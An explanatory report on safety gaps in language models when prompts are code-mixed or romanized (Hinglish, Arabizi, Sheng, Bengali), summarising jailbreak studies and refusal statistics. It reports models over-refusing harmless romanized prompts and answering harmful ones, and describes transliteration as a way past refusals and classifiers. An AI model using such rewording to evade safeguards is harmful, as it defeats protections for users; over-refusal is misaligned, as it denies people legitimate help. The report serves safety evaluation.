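# Code-mixed and transliterated prompts as blind spots in language model safety

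## How do people mix languages and scripts online, and which safeguards read the result?

Code-mixed text uses two or more languages within one sentence or message. Romanized text uses Latin letters for a language that normally has another script, such as Hindi or Arabic, usually without fixed spelling. The two often occur together, especially in South Asia, where a message may combine Hindi grammar with English nouns and contain no Devanagari, the script of printed Hindi. People now write this way to chatbots as well as to friends. To keep chatbots from giving harmful help, companies train the underlying language model to decline certain requests, and may also use separate programs to screen users' messages and the model's replies. Developers have built and tested these safeguards mostly on standard written languages, primarily English. The evidence conflicts on whether they work as well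 on code-mixed and romanized text.

Researchers differ slightly in how they use the terms code-switching and code-mixing. *A Survey of Code-switched Speech and Language Processing* (2019) defines code-switching as a shift from one language to another within a single utterance, and gives code-mixing as another term for it. *Complexity Metric for Code-Mixed Social Media Text* (2017) uses code-switching for changes between sentences and code-mixing for changes within one, but notes that the literature uses the terms interchangeably. Transliteration converts text from one script to another by sound or letter, without translating it. Sharma, Meesala and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *The Invisible Gap* with the greeting *aap kaise hain* ("how are you?"), which is written in Latin letters but keeps its Hindi words, grammar and register.

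Here is one harmless sentence in four forms.

| Form | Sentence |
|---|---|
| English | The school will stay closed tomorrow. |
| Hindi in Devanagari | कल विद्यालय बंद रहेगा। |
| Romanized Hindi | Kal vidyalay band rahega. |
| Hinglish | Kal school closed rahega. |

The Devanagari and romanized lines hold the same four words. Hinglish is Hindi mixed with English, usually written in Latin letters. The Hinglish line replaces two of the words with English ones and keeps the Hindi word order and verb. Microsoft's *Cracking code-mixing* points out that Hinglish speakers use *school* far more often than *vidyalay*. The grammar also blocks some direct substitutions, most notably of verbs. In the romanized line, *band* ("closed") could be mistaken for the English word with the same spelling.

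Longer messages can switch their main language partway through. In *MMT* (Dalal, Srivastava and Singh, 2023), annotators named the language that supplies a tweet's grammar and the language that supplies the inserted words. One example is "items ko cart me daal ke app band kar dena is not funny", a complaint about people who fill a shopping cart and then close the app. It counts as Hindi with English embedded, although it ends in plain English.

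### Roman Urdu, Arabizi and Sheng

Urdu normally uses a right-to-left script of Persian and Arabic origin. Roman Urdu is the same language in Latin letters, often mixed with English words. Everyday spoken Urdu and Hindi share most of their grammar and common vocabulary, so the main difference between them in writing is the script. Romanization removes that difference. *Kal school band rahega* could be either Roman Urdu or Hinglish, and nothing in the sentence would help a program identify which.

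Arabizi is informal Arabic written in Latin letters and digits. Al Almaoui, Bouillon and Hengchen (2025), in *Arabizi vs LLMs*, describe it as a hybrid form that represents spoken dialects and lacks formal structure. The digits stand for sounds that Latin letters do not cover, and some resemble the Arabic letter they replace. For example, 3 looks like a mirrored ع (ʿayn, a consonant made in the throat). The digit 7 stands for ح (a strong h) and 2 for the glottal stop, so a Levantine speaker can write *keef so7tak?* ("how is your health?"). Spelling also varies by region. In Egypt, 2 may also stand for the letter q, because Cairo speakers pronounce that letter as a glottal stop, and a Moroccan writer who grew up with French spelling tends to write *ch* where an Egyptian writes *sh*.

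Sheng, a Kenyan urban variety built on Swahili, English and other Kenyan languages, needs no change of script because Swahili already uses Latin letters. Etori and Gini (2025), in *RideKE*, trace it to working-class neighbourhoods of Nairobi, where young people developed it before it spread across ages and classes. One complaint in their collection of tweets about ride-hailing apps reads "kucancel trips ndio wanajua lately", roughly "cancelling trips is all they know these days". The word *kucancel* is itself mixed, with a Swahili prefix attached to an English verb. Sheng has several words for a house, including *keja*, *hao* and *digs*, and its vocabulary changes quickly and can differ between neighbourhoods of the same city.

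### Why people write this way, and why spelling varies

People type other languages in Latin script partly because of their devices. Early mobile phones and chat systems in the Arab world mostly handled only Latin letters, and many people kept the habit after Arabic keyboards arrived. *Complexity Metric for Code-Mixed Social Media Text* attributes the use of Latin script in Indian posts to the convenience of a regular keyboard, and Das, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *Indi-RomCoM*, add character limits and the ease of typing by sound on a smartphone.

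Habits of speech matter at least as much. Multilingual people mixed languages aloud long before they did so online, most often among peers with similar fluency in each language. In *What is India speaking*, Parshad, Chand and colleagues (2014) compared speech data with the Indian census and found that urban speakers who count as Hindi-English bilinguals could not sustain fluent Hindi and spoke Hinglish instead, while rural speakers used only Hindi. Schooling helps explain this. According to an article in The Conversation, fluent English brings prestige and better work in India, but learning it takes rich exposure that the urban upper classes largely keep to themselves, so a mixed style that more people can learn may spread faster than English. Someone who went to an English-medium school may also speak Hindi all day but seldom write Devanagari.

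People also choose their language and script to suit the recipient. In *Analysing Emergent Users' Text Messages Data and Exploring its Benefits* (2018), 82.8% of participants (±6.4 points) wrote Roman Urdu to some of their contacts and English to others. Their main reasons for using Roman Urdu were that it conveyed the message easily and that they expected the recipient to understand it. Annotators for *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) judged Hindi-English mixing more natural in Roman script because people write it that way informally. The same message in standard language can sound stiff to a friend, and Sheng in particular marks its speaker as young and urban.

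Unlike Chinese, which has pinyin, South Asian languages have no common standard for Latin spelling, as *Processing South Asian Languages Written in the Latin Script* (2020) explains, so people spell words by sound and spellings vary. The plain Latin alphabet also has too few letters to represent all the distinctions in the sounds and the original script. In *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali*, Pant, Newpane and colleagues (2026) converted Nepali from Devanagari into lower-case Latin letters by a mechanical scheme, after which *pani* meant both "also" and "water". In a sample of 1,233 sentences, 13.8% of the running text consisted of words whose Latin spelling stood for two or more distinct Devanagari spellings.

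Unlike that scheme, people do not give every word one spelling. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025), a study of messages to an Indian service for maternal and newborn health, includes this romanized Hindi question: "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye". The writer is asking what one should and should not do in the eighth month of pregnancy, and spells *kya* ("what") two ways in one line and drops a vowel from *karna* ("to do") both times.

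### How common it is

Nobody has a full count of the people who mix languages or scripts online. Microsoft says the worldwide amount of code-mixing is difficult to estimate and uses social media as a proxy. Sharma and colleagues write that hundreds of millions of Indians use romanized text with digital systems, though this is only a rough figure.

The most useful figures for chatbots come from Khullar and colleagues, because their messages are real questions that people sent privately to a service. They sampled 3,153 messages from about 133,000 WhatsApp conversations and report that 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones were romanized. Their counts give 64% for Punjabi, 45% for Kannada, 41% for Nepali and 39% for Marathi. The messages all come from one organisation, whose users are typically pregnant women, mothers and other carers, and the sample was stratified, so these shares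 may not match the organisation's full traffic. Shares also differ between services. Pant and colleagues cite a Nepali chatbot for sexual and reproductive health whose users wrote 61.0% of their queries in romanized Nepali, compared with 41% in the maternal health sample. For Roman Urdu, the 2018 text-message study is old but still informative. It found that 73.2% of participants (±6.6 points) said they generally typed in Roman Urdu, though its margins of error suggest a sample of fewer than 200 people.

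Studies of public posts report lower numbers. Dalal and colleagues had 5,346 tweets on Indian topics labelled by hand, and 11.45% of them were code-mixed. India Education Diary's *Hinglish Helps Users Engage More Effectively with a Broader Audience*, an account of a 2024 study from IIT Delhi, reports that more than 34% of 17,000 users on X preferred Hinglish, and that its use there grew by about 2% a year between 2014 and 2022. These results don't necessarily conflict, since the first is a share of tweets and the second a share of users. Neither covers private messages, where informal writing is most common.

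Automatic counts miss much of this mixing. Twitter's language detector labelled most of the Hinglish tweets in the hand-labelled sample as English or Hindi. It was right on 94.5% of the English tweets and 46.2% of the other tweets. In Etori and Gini's dataset of Kenyan tweets, an off-the-shelf detector identified Indonesian as the second most common language, ahead of Swahili. Native speakers had to pick out the Sheng by hand.

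East African figures are fewer and narrower. Etori and Gini report that Swahili and Sheng made up about 30% of their 29,623 tweets, and Kenyan English the rest. They searched for three ride-hailing companies between 2017 and 2023 and kept only English and English-mixed posts, so the figure describes those companies' customers, not Kenyans at large. *Beyond Metrics* (Ochieng, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) analysed two Nairobi health chat groups and found that about 40% of messages mixed languages. In the *AfriSwitch* (2026) speech recordings, Swahili speakers changed language an average of 10.29 times per utterance, usually in short bursts, but the corpus was built to collect code-switching, so it can't be used to estimate how often people do it.

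Evidence for the Arab world is even more limited. Al Almaoui and colleagues describe Arabizi as widely used on social media, but that doesn't establish what share of messages use it.

### The path of one message

Suppose a parent types *Kal school band hai kya?* ("Is the school closed tomorrow?") to a school's chatbot. In a system with a full set of safeguards, the message first goes through an input classifier, also called a guard model when it is itself a language model. The classifier gives the message a label or a score for categories such as violence or self-harm. The operator sets the score that triggers an action, such as a block, a message with a helpline number or a note to a human reviewer. Developers train the classifier first on general text and then on prompts that people or other models have labelled safe or unsafe under a written policy. It can process Hinglish correctly only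 to the extent that Hinglish appeared in that training data.

The message then reaches the main model. At this point, any refusal is part of the model's reply, not the decision of a separate program. Developers first trained the model to predict enormous amounts of text, which is how it learned languages. They then trained it on sample conversations and ratings of its answers, and during this stage it learned to decline certain requests. A model can therefore understand a form of writing reasonably well from the web but have seen very few refusals in it. Romanized South Asian text was scarce even for the earlier stage, according to *Processing South Asian Languages Written in the Latin Script*, because much of it is personal communication that is not generally available as training data.

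An output classifier, trained on labelled replies, reads the model's reply, often together with the prompt, before the parent sees it. The reply may not be in the language the parent used, or even the one the developer asked for. When Sharma and colleagues told models to rewrite 142 English answers in romanized Telugu, Gemini 2.5 Flash included native script in 24 of them and Qwen3.5-35B returned 16 in unchanged English. An English reply to a Hinglish question may well be easier for the output classifier to judge than the question was for the input classifier.

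Many products have fewer layers than this. A developer who downloads an open-weight model gets whatever refusals its makers trained into it and has to add classifiers separately. All the layers work on tokens, the short pieces a tokenizer cuts text into, so an unusual spelling reaches every layer in unusual pieces.

### Counting the failures

The table below gives invented counts for a model and an input classifier, each tested alone on 100 prompts per row.

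| Prompts | Model refuses | Model answers | Model deflects | Classifier flags as unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, English | 85 | 10 | 5 | 90 |
| Harmful, Hinglish | 60 | 15 | 25 | 65 |
| Harmless, English | 4 | 94 | 2 | 5 |
| Harmless, Hinglish | 6 | 74 | 20 | 8 |

A refusal explicitly declines to carry out a request. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test prompts that receive a harmful answer, here 10% in English and 15% in Hinglish. A deflection neither refuses nor fulfils the request, often because the model did not understand it. For example, a model asked how to do something might explain what a word means or say that the message is unclear. Human raters or an LLM judge (another language model given labelling instructions) sort the replies into these columns.

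The measured drop in safety between English and Hinglish depends on which column is used. Refusals of harmful prompts fall by 25 points, but harmful answers rise by only 5 points, and deflections account for the other 20. A deflection causes no harm on that occasion, but it does not show that the model recognised the danger, and a later model with better Hinglish might answer the same prompt in full.

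Recall, the share of risky messages that a system recognises as risky, drops from 90% to 65% for the classifier. In Hinglish, the classifier produces 8 false positives (harmless messages it flags) and the model produces 6 (harmless messages it refuses). The model also deflects 20 harmless Hinglish prompts, which are not counted as false positives even though those users got no help.

Multiplying the layers' failure rates also doesn't give a reliable combined rate, because the layers may fail on the same prompts. The classifier misses 35 of the harmful Hinglish prompts. If its mistakes were independent of the model's, about 5 of those 35 would get a harmful answer (15% of 35). If the same odd spellings confuse both, the number could be as high as 15, in which case the classifier would have added no protection. Layers trained on similar, mostly English examples are likely to share some blind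 spots.

### Ordinary writers and people who want to evade a filter

Most people who write to a chatbot in Hinglish or Arabizi do so because they write that way to everyone. A few do it because they hope a filter will miss the message. Someone may also ask for something harmful in Hinglish without thinking about filters, because that is how they normally write. The text can be identical in all these cases, so the form alone is almost no evidence of motive. If the maternal health service had treated romanization as a warning sign, it would have held up about four in five of the Hindi messages in the sample.

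A test should measure different things for ordinary writers and for people trying to evade safeguards. An ordinary writer sends a message once, in whatever spelling comes to mind, and is badly served by a missed sign of distress, a wrong refusal or a deflection. The right measure for that writer is the average failure rate across naturally written messages. Someone trying to evade safeguards can reword and try again, and needs to succeed only once. With the invented 15% attack success rate and five independent attempts, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%. Real attempts are seldom independent, because a model that refuses one wording will often refuse the next, so the true figure would usually be between 15% and 56%.

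## Do models refuse less when Hindi or Arabic is mixed or romanized?

Most tests find that models refuse less, but many of the replies that aren't refusals simply misunderstand the question. Al Ghanim, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi*, found both effects in GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, two leading models of the time. They took 520 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a widely used English test set, had GPT-3.5 translate them into standard Arabic, and proofread the result. They then converted the Arabic letter by letter into Arabizi and into the accented transliteration that learners and scholars use. They sorted the replies by hand because automatic labels would have been unreliable. One model, for example, answered a question about making a bomb with instructions concerning an Egyptian desert called "the bomb".

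GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet both refused at least 95% of the prompts in standard Arabic. GPT-4 refused only about a third of the transliterated prompts, and even fewer of the Arabizi ones. Claude still refused about nine in ten transliterated prompts, but only around half of those in Arabizi. Unsafe answers rose much less than refusals fell. GPT-4's went from 2.5% to about 12% in its worst condition, and Claude's from almost none to about 5%. In most of the other replies, the model misunderstood the prompt, or only translated it or converted it back into Arabic script.

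Both models understood Arabizi more easily when it contained no digits, and they then gave both more refusals and more unsafe answers. Some refusals had nothing to do with harm. Claude refused a harmless request in transliterated Arabic for a blog post about friendship and love, saying it could not reproduce copyrighted material. It cited copyright in at least 14% of its refusals of transliterated prompts, so its high refusal rate there partly reflects confusion.

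### Ten languages mixed with English

Al Ghanim and colleagues changed only the script, while Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) changed the mix of languages in their prompts for *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*. They generated these prompts with the Matrix Language Frame model, which the linguist Carol Myers-Scotton published in 1993. In this model, a matrix language provides the grammar of a sentence, and words from an embedded language fit where that grammar allows. In *Kal school closed rahega*, the matrix language is Hindi and the embedded language is English.

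Every prompt embedded English in another language, with 60% of the text in that matrix language and 40% in English. The matrix languages were Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, German, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. A general set of 814 prompts covered harms that most cultures recognise, such as extremism and violence. A local set had about 30 prompts per language on regional sensitivities, such as caste discrimination for Hindi and religious marginalisation for Arabic. Three small open models answered the prompts, and GPT-4o alone classified each reply as harmful or not.

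The table gives the percentage of replies that GPT-4o labelled harmful, first for the English prompts and then for the code-mixed ones.

| Prompts | Phi-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, average of ten languages | 9.2 → 67.6 | 27.8 → 49.1 | 18.2 → 72.1 |
| General, Hindi | 5.4 → 74.2 | 39.2 → 65.3 | 18.9 → 73.1 |
| General, Arabic | 5.4 → 70.0 | 32.4 → 42.2 | 16.2 → 77.1 |
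| Local, average of ten languages | 36.6 → 68.7 | 74.8 → 84.1 | 74.2 → 84.7 |
| Local, Hindi | 45.0 → 72.2 | 80.0 → 93.1 | 75.0 → 86.3 |
| Local, Arabic | 30.0 → 56.2 | 77.1 → 91.1 | 70.0 → 81.1 |

The local prompts start from a much higher rate of harmful replies because the models often missed the harm even in English. Recognizing the harm in a question about caste requires knowledge of a particular society, and safety training probably contains far more examples of openly violent requests. The high starting rate leaves less room for an increase, so the local rises look smaller than they are. On the Hindi prompts, Llama's harmful replies rose by 26 points in the general set and 13 in the local set, but the general rise was equal to 43% of the replies that had been safe in English, compared with 66% for the local rise.

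Phi-4B's highest code-mixed rate was in German, at 84.3%, compared with 8.1% in English. German already uses Latin letters, so romanization can't be the cause there. The published Hindi and Bengali examples are in Latin letters, so the test combined mixing with romanization for those languages and can't separate their effects.

### Which words influenced the replies

Banerjee and colleagues also tried to explain the failures by measuring how much each word of a prompt influenced the reply. They used integrated gradients, which moves in small steps from a blank input to the actual prompt and adds up how strongly the output responds to each word at each step. They scaled the scores to between 0 and 1.

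One of their examples is a prejudiced question about immigrants damaging historical sites. Mistral avoided the harmful premise in English but accepted it in Hindi-English. The score for "destruction" was 0.92 in English, while its Hindi counterpart *nuksan* scored 0.33. Sensitive words that stayed in English also lost influence in the mixed sentence: "immigrants" fell from 0.87 to 0.41 and "deface" from 0.79 to 0.28. The score for the neutral word "sites" hardly changed.

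To compare many prompts, they replaced each word's score with the reciprocal of its rank, so the most influential word gets 1, the second ½ and the tenth 0.1. They then subtracted a word's value in the mixed prompt from its value in the English one. A drop from first place to fourth counts as 0.75, while a drop from tenth to twentieth counts as only 0.05. When the English prompt got a safe reply but the mixed version got a harmful one, words such as "parasites" and "disgusting" lost a lot of influence. The ranks changed little when both replies were safe or both were harmful.

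This pattern fits the explanation, but it doesn't prove that lost influence caused the harmful replies. The method measures influence on the reply the model gave. A refusal that objects to prejudice will depend on the prejudiced words, while an answer that accepts the premise may depend more on the rest of the question. The different reply could therefore have caused the change in scores.

In a further experiment on Mistral, translating only the most toxic words produced much less harm than full mixing, which counts against the simplest version of the explanation, that toxic words lose their influence in translation. With Bengali, 64% of replies were harmful under full mixing, 28% when only the most toxic word was translated, and 18% when the two most toxic words were, which is close to the model's rate in plain English (20%). Translating less toxic words instead gave an average of 64–65%,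 compared with about 72% for full mixing. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the context around a toxic word matters more than the word itself. Refusal seems to depend partly on the rest of the sentence, which natural mixing also changes.

### How far the results can be trusted

GPT-4o's labels are one source of doubt, because native speakers who checked a sample of code-mixed replies disagreed with 16.7% of its Hindi labels and 20% of its Bengali labels. If every Hindi disagreement were a harmless reply that GPT-4o had labeled harmful, Phi-4B's rate of harmful replies to general Hindi prompts would fall from 74% to about 57%, still ten times its English rate. A similar error in Arabic would erase Llama's rise from 32% to 42%.

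Two papers give reason to expect such errors in Arabic. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, used human checks and found that GPT-4o had a high rate of false positives when judging the safety of Arabic replies. *Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS* (Abed, Khan and colleagues, 2026) also found that GPT-4o performed poorly as a safety judge compared with human annotators. Both findings concern ordinary Arabic, and mixed text is unlikely to be easier to judge.

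The counts are also small. All the English rates for general prompts are multiples of 1/74, which implies about 74 prompts per language and a margin of error of up to about 11 points on any single rate. The code-mixed rates don't fit that denominator, so they may be averages of several runs or be based on a different number of replies. Either way, the very large rises for Phi-4B and Mistral hold, but differences between individual languages deserve little weight.

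The test can't show how using generated prompts affects the results. These prompts mix languages by grammatical rules and at a fixed ratio, while real messages range from one borrowed word to almost pure English, and people spell the same word in several ways. Messier spelling could weaken refusals further, or it could make more replies miss the point and so cause less harm.

The comparison with English also leaves open whether the models would have failed in plain Hindi. Other tests suggest that standard Hindi reduces refusals relatively little. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), four larger open models refused 72–82% of harmful prompts in English and 76–80% in Hindi when the prompts suggested ordinary deployment. The Hindi rate was higher for two models and lower for the other two. Results in Tamil were less consistent, with two Qwen models refusing 16 percentage points less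 often than in English and Gemma-3-27B refusing slightly more often.

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) ran a more direct control in *Minionese*, testing the same Llama-3.1-8B on 385 AdvBench prompts in both Devanagari and Latin script. The model failed to refuse 15% of the prompts in machine-translated Hindi and 99% after a program romanized that Hindi. This is strong evidence that romanization removes refusals in a small model, but much weaker evidence about harm, because Ifebi and colleagues counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack. They discarded incoherent replies, but their filter checked only language, characters and length, so a fluent answer to the wrong question would have passed.

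### Arabizi in small open models

In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) also measured refusals of harmless prompts. They gave five small models 210 harmful and 520 harmless prompts in several forms of Arabic. About half of the harmless prompts were on sensitive subjects. The table shows the percentage each model refused.

| Model | Harmful, standard Arabic | Harmful, Arabizi | Harmless, standard Arabic | Harmless, Arabizi |
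|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 94.8 | 70.0 | 10.8 | 45.0 |
| Fanar-9B | 93.3 | 43.8 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 94.3 | 83.8 | 16.0 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.2 | 22.9 | 6.0 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6 | 30.0 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Llama refuses a larger share of harmful Arabizi prompts than the other models, but it also refuses half of the harmless ones. The gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts shrinks from 78 percentage points in standard Arabic to 34 in Arabizi, so its refusals are a much weaker sign that a request was dangerous. Ordinary Arabizi writers would find Llama and ALLaM frustrating to use, while Fanar and the Qwen models would mostly reply but would let many more harmful requests through.

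Building a model for Arabic did not prevent the drop in refusals. Fanar, which is Arabic-centred like ALLaM, refused half as many harmful prompts when they were written in Latin letters and digits. Colloquial language explains only part of this drop, because Fanar still refused 88% of harmful prompts in Egyptian Arabic and Qwen2.5-7B refused 74%. The change of script seems to matter more.

These numbers are also uncertain. GPT-4o-mini wrote the Arabizi prompts, and annotators who checked 30 of them judged 22 natural or mostly natural, 6 understandable but unnatural, and 2 invalid or changed in meaning. The automatic judge identified refusals correctly in 77.5% of the Arabizi cases they audited, against 90% in standard Arabic. An error of that size could account for Llama's 10-point drop on harmful prompts, but could hardly account for the drops of 50 to 63 points in Fanar and the Qwen models.

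Across all forms of Arabic, Zbib and colleagues examined 44 replies to harmful prompts that contained no effective refusal, and judged only 25 of them harmful. Of the rest, 9 partly refused, 6 were confused and 4 were safe redirections. Only ten of the 44 were replies to Arabizi, too few to tell whether confusion is more common there. Three of the five models date from 2024, so the results mostly describe an older generation even though the test is recent.

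### Bengali in three written forms

Results for newer models come mainly from Bengali. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) points out that earlier South Asian benchmarks generally treated Bengali as one language and did not isolate its romanized or mixed forms. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the same 1,351 prompts in Bengali script, in code-mixed form and in romanized form. Of these, 314 were offensive but asked for no harmful help, so the right response was a useful answer. The right response to the other 1,037 was a refusal or a safe redirection.

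In the table, "appropriate" is the percentage of all replies that handled the prompt correctly. "Complied" is the percentage of the 1,037 harmful requests that a model went along with to some degree.

| Model | Appropriate: Bengali script / mixed / romanized | Complied: Bengali script / mixed / romanized |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.3 / 87.9 / 80.1 | 24.3 / 23.3 / 29.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.1 / 77.8 / 76.9 | 37.2 / 41.1 / 40.5 |
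| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.2 / 77.1 / 69.8 | 37.3 / 37.2 / 41.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 72.7 / 71.0 / 62.4 | 44.2 / 47.5 / 53.0 |
| Command A+ | 78.5 / 74.9 / 59.1 | 32.0 / 34.9 / 17.8 |
| TigerLLM | 72.2 / 73.4 / 59.9 | 39.8 / 35.4 / 21.9 |
| Average | 78.3 / 77.0 / 68.0 | 35.8 / 36.6 / 34.0 |

Romanization lowered appropriate replies by 10 points on average, but average compliance hardly changed because opposite shifts in different models nearly cancelled out. Compliance fell steeply in Command A+ and in TigerLLM, a model specialised in Bengali, apparently because they couldn't follow romanized text. On the offensive prompts that deserved a useful answer, appropriate replies fell from 71% to 25% for Command A+ and from 76% to 33% for TigerLLM. In the other four models, average compliance rose from about 36% to 41%. GPT-4.1 mini, for instance, refused to write misinformation about a political candidate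 when asked in Bengali script but wrote it when the same request was romanized.

Mixing had little effect, in sharp contrast to Banerjee and colleagues' results. Several differences between the tests could explain this. Kabir and colleagues compared mixed text with Bengali, not English, so their comparison leaves out any protection the models had already lost in Bengali. Their mixed prompts also kept most words in Bengali script. A program replaced about 40% of the words with English, Hindi or Urdu ones and ignored the grammar, so the prompts don't resemble the romanized mixture people usually type. Kabir and colleagues also tested newer models, most of them much larger. Their result is weak evidence that newer models handle everyday Bengali-English safely.

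The compliance figures are also less reliable than those for appropriate replies. Two language models judged each reply, and a third decided when they disagreed. The first two agreed on appropriateness 82% of the time but on compliance only 48%, partly because they treated partial answers and redirections differently. Only 5–22% of replies to harmful prompts gave substantial or directly usable help, so the compliance rates include many minor or ambiguous cases. Nobody checked the machine-made romanization by hand.

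### Has the gap shrunk?

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) gave commercial models harmful requests in English and in Hindi translation, each with the address of a web page that would help with it. A model could decline to open the page, or open it and still refuse to help. Claude Haiku 4.5 opened the page for 25% of Hindi requests and 21% of English ones. Once it had opened the page, 63% of its answers to Hindi requests were harmful, against 44% for English. Multiplying the two rates gives a harmful answer to roughly 16% of Hindi requests and 9% of English ones. The same calculation gives about 21% for Hindi and 11% for English with Claude Sonnet 4, 33% and 29% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 43% and 22% with GPT-4.1.

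So these models were less safe even in Hindi that was neither mixed nor romanized, at least when they had a tool and a helpful source. By contrast, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* found near-equal refusal rates when open models responded to harmful prompts directly. A model may refuse a blunt request equally often in both languages and still be easier to lead into harmful behavior over several steps in Hindi.

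Findings in the wider literature conflict on whether mixing and romanization make jailbreaks more or less successful. *Code Mixologist* (2026), a survey of code-mixed language models, describes mixing within a sentence as a potent way around safety filters and cites work on phonetic spelling as further evidence. *IndicJR* (2026) reports that jailbreaks succeeded less often on romanized and mixed text, with the largest drop in Urdu. In *TukaBench* (2026), mixing mostly lowered attack success in African languages, including for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1.

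We can still make a rough comparison over time for models that were widely available when researchers tested them. In 2024, refusal rates for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet fell by 9 to 78 points when prompts changed from standard Arabic to a Latin-letter form, depending on the model and the spelling. In the 2026 Bengali test, romanization lowered the rate of appropriate replies to harmful requests by 5 to 13 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma 4 and Llama 4 Maverick. Harmful answers show no similar improvement, rising by 1 to 10 points in the Arabic test and by 3 to 9 points in the Bengali one.

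The languages, prompts and judging rules all differ, and the four newer models are mostly cheaper or smaller ones, not the flagships of late 2026. Still, the pattern makes sense if newer models understand romanized text much better. They would refuse more harmful requests because they misread fewer, but they would also be able to answer some that an older model would have misread.

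## What is known about Sheng and other African mixed writing?

There appears to be no public test of whether language models refuse harmful requests written in Sheng. The available evidence is indirect and comes from collections of Sheng messages gathered for other purposes and from safety tests in Swahili, Swahili mixed with English, and other African languages.

The closest work is on hate speech. *Cross-Lingual model for hate speech detection on Twitter* (Kariuki, 2023), a master's thesis at Strathmore University in Nairobi, covers Swahili and Swahili-English slang. *State of NLP in Kenya* (2024), a survey of Kenyan language technology, lists an older set of 260,000 tweets in Swahili, English and other African languages, labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The thesis and the tweet collection both concern labelling posts, so they don't show how a chatbot would answer a request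 in Sheng. The more recent *Kiswahili Hate speech dataset* (Lisalitsa, 2026) contains 6,451 mostly Kenyan posts and comments in Swahili only.

Other collections include Sheng but don't test safety. Etori and Gini labelled their ride-hailing tweets for sentiment and emotion. *Benchmarking Sociolinguistic Diversity in Swahili NLP* (2025) gathered 2,170 written answers about health from Kenyans, some of which contain Sheng. Sheng also keeps changing. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, held a roundtable with ten researchers who work on Swahili. According to Mwanaspoti's *Why Kiswahili content moderation is nightmare for social media giants*, participants said that changes in Swahili and Sheng make it harder to collect data and to train models that generalise. A Sheng safety test would need new vocabulary every few years to stay realistic.

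### How well do models understand Sheng?

The best evidence comes from the Nairobi health chats that Ochieng and colleagues analysed, though it concerns comprehension, not safety. Young people living with HIV in the city's informal settlements wrote the messages in two WhatsApp groups, with a medical facilitator present. Of 6,556 messages, Ochieng and colleagues kept the 3,719 that had at least three words. Across all language combinations, 578 of these (16%) contained some Sheng, nearly always alongside Swahili or English, and only two were entirely in Sheng.

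Seven models labelled each message as positive, negative or neutral and explained their choice. The researchers hoped to use such labels to alert the facilitator to negative messages. Overall scores are a poor guide to which models could do this, because a program that always answered "neutral" would have been right about the 94% of messages that were neutral. Mistral-7B had the highest overall score, but GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were better at finding the rare negative messages.

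The negative messages were less likely than the rest to be in English. Messages with some Sheng made up 16% of the total but 27% of the negative ones (37 of 137). Messages purely in English made up 37% of the total but 18% of the negative ones. A system that reads English well and Sheng badly would therefore do worst on the messages the facilitator most needs to see.

The first author, who speaks all the languages involved, read the models' explanations for 261 messages. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo usually translated the Swahili and Sheng correctly. In one mixed message, GPT-4 Turbo identified *kuniboo* ("bore me") as Sheng. Gemma-7B labelled the whole message Sheng and mistranslated it, and the four remaining models also mistranslated it. The weaker models often relied on the English words in a message and missed feelings expressed in the rest. All seven models date from 2023 or early 2024, so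 current ones probably understand more. Still, the study shows that a model can seem to understand a mixed message while missing its most important part.

### Harmful requests in seven African languages

The most detailed source on safety is *TukaBench*, a benchmark by Akinode, Li and colleagues. It covers Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, isiXhosa, Swahili and Yoruba, with 986 prompts per language in five sets.

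| Set | Prompts | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Translated | 100 | Harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a widely used English test, with their Western setting kept |
| Adapted | 100 | The same requests moved to African settings |
| Locally written | 343 | New harmful requests that people in Nigeria wrote in English, and translators then fitted to each language's region |
| Code-switched | 343 | The locally written requests with English mixed into the African language |
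| Harmless | 100 | JailbreakBench's harmless requests on similar subjects |

The isiXhosa part contains only 643 prompts because it has no code-switched set. Adapting a request meant adding local names and institutions. For example, a prompt about cheating in exams was changed to mention Uganda's national school exams. Native speakers corrected all the translations, which were first generated by machine.

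GPT-4.1 then labelled each reply as a harmful answer ("jailbroken"), a refusal or a deflection. The table shows the percentage of replies with each label, first in English and then averaged over six African languages (all but isiXhosa). These figures combine the translated, adapted and locally written prompts.

| Model | Jailbroken | Refused | Deflected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 39.9 → 38.1 | 56.3 → 17.8 | 3.8 → 44.1 |
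| GPT-5.2 | 5.8 → 9.3 | 90.7 → 83.1 | 3.5 → 7.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9 → 32.6 | 81.0 → 43.4 | 5.0 → 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9 → 7.5 | 80.7 → 79.9 | 8.4 → 12.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.1 → 15.6 | 64.8 → 75.5 | 9.1 → 8.9 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 11.4 → 18.5 | 83.0 → 61.1 | 5.6 → 20.4 |
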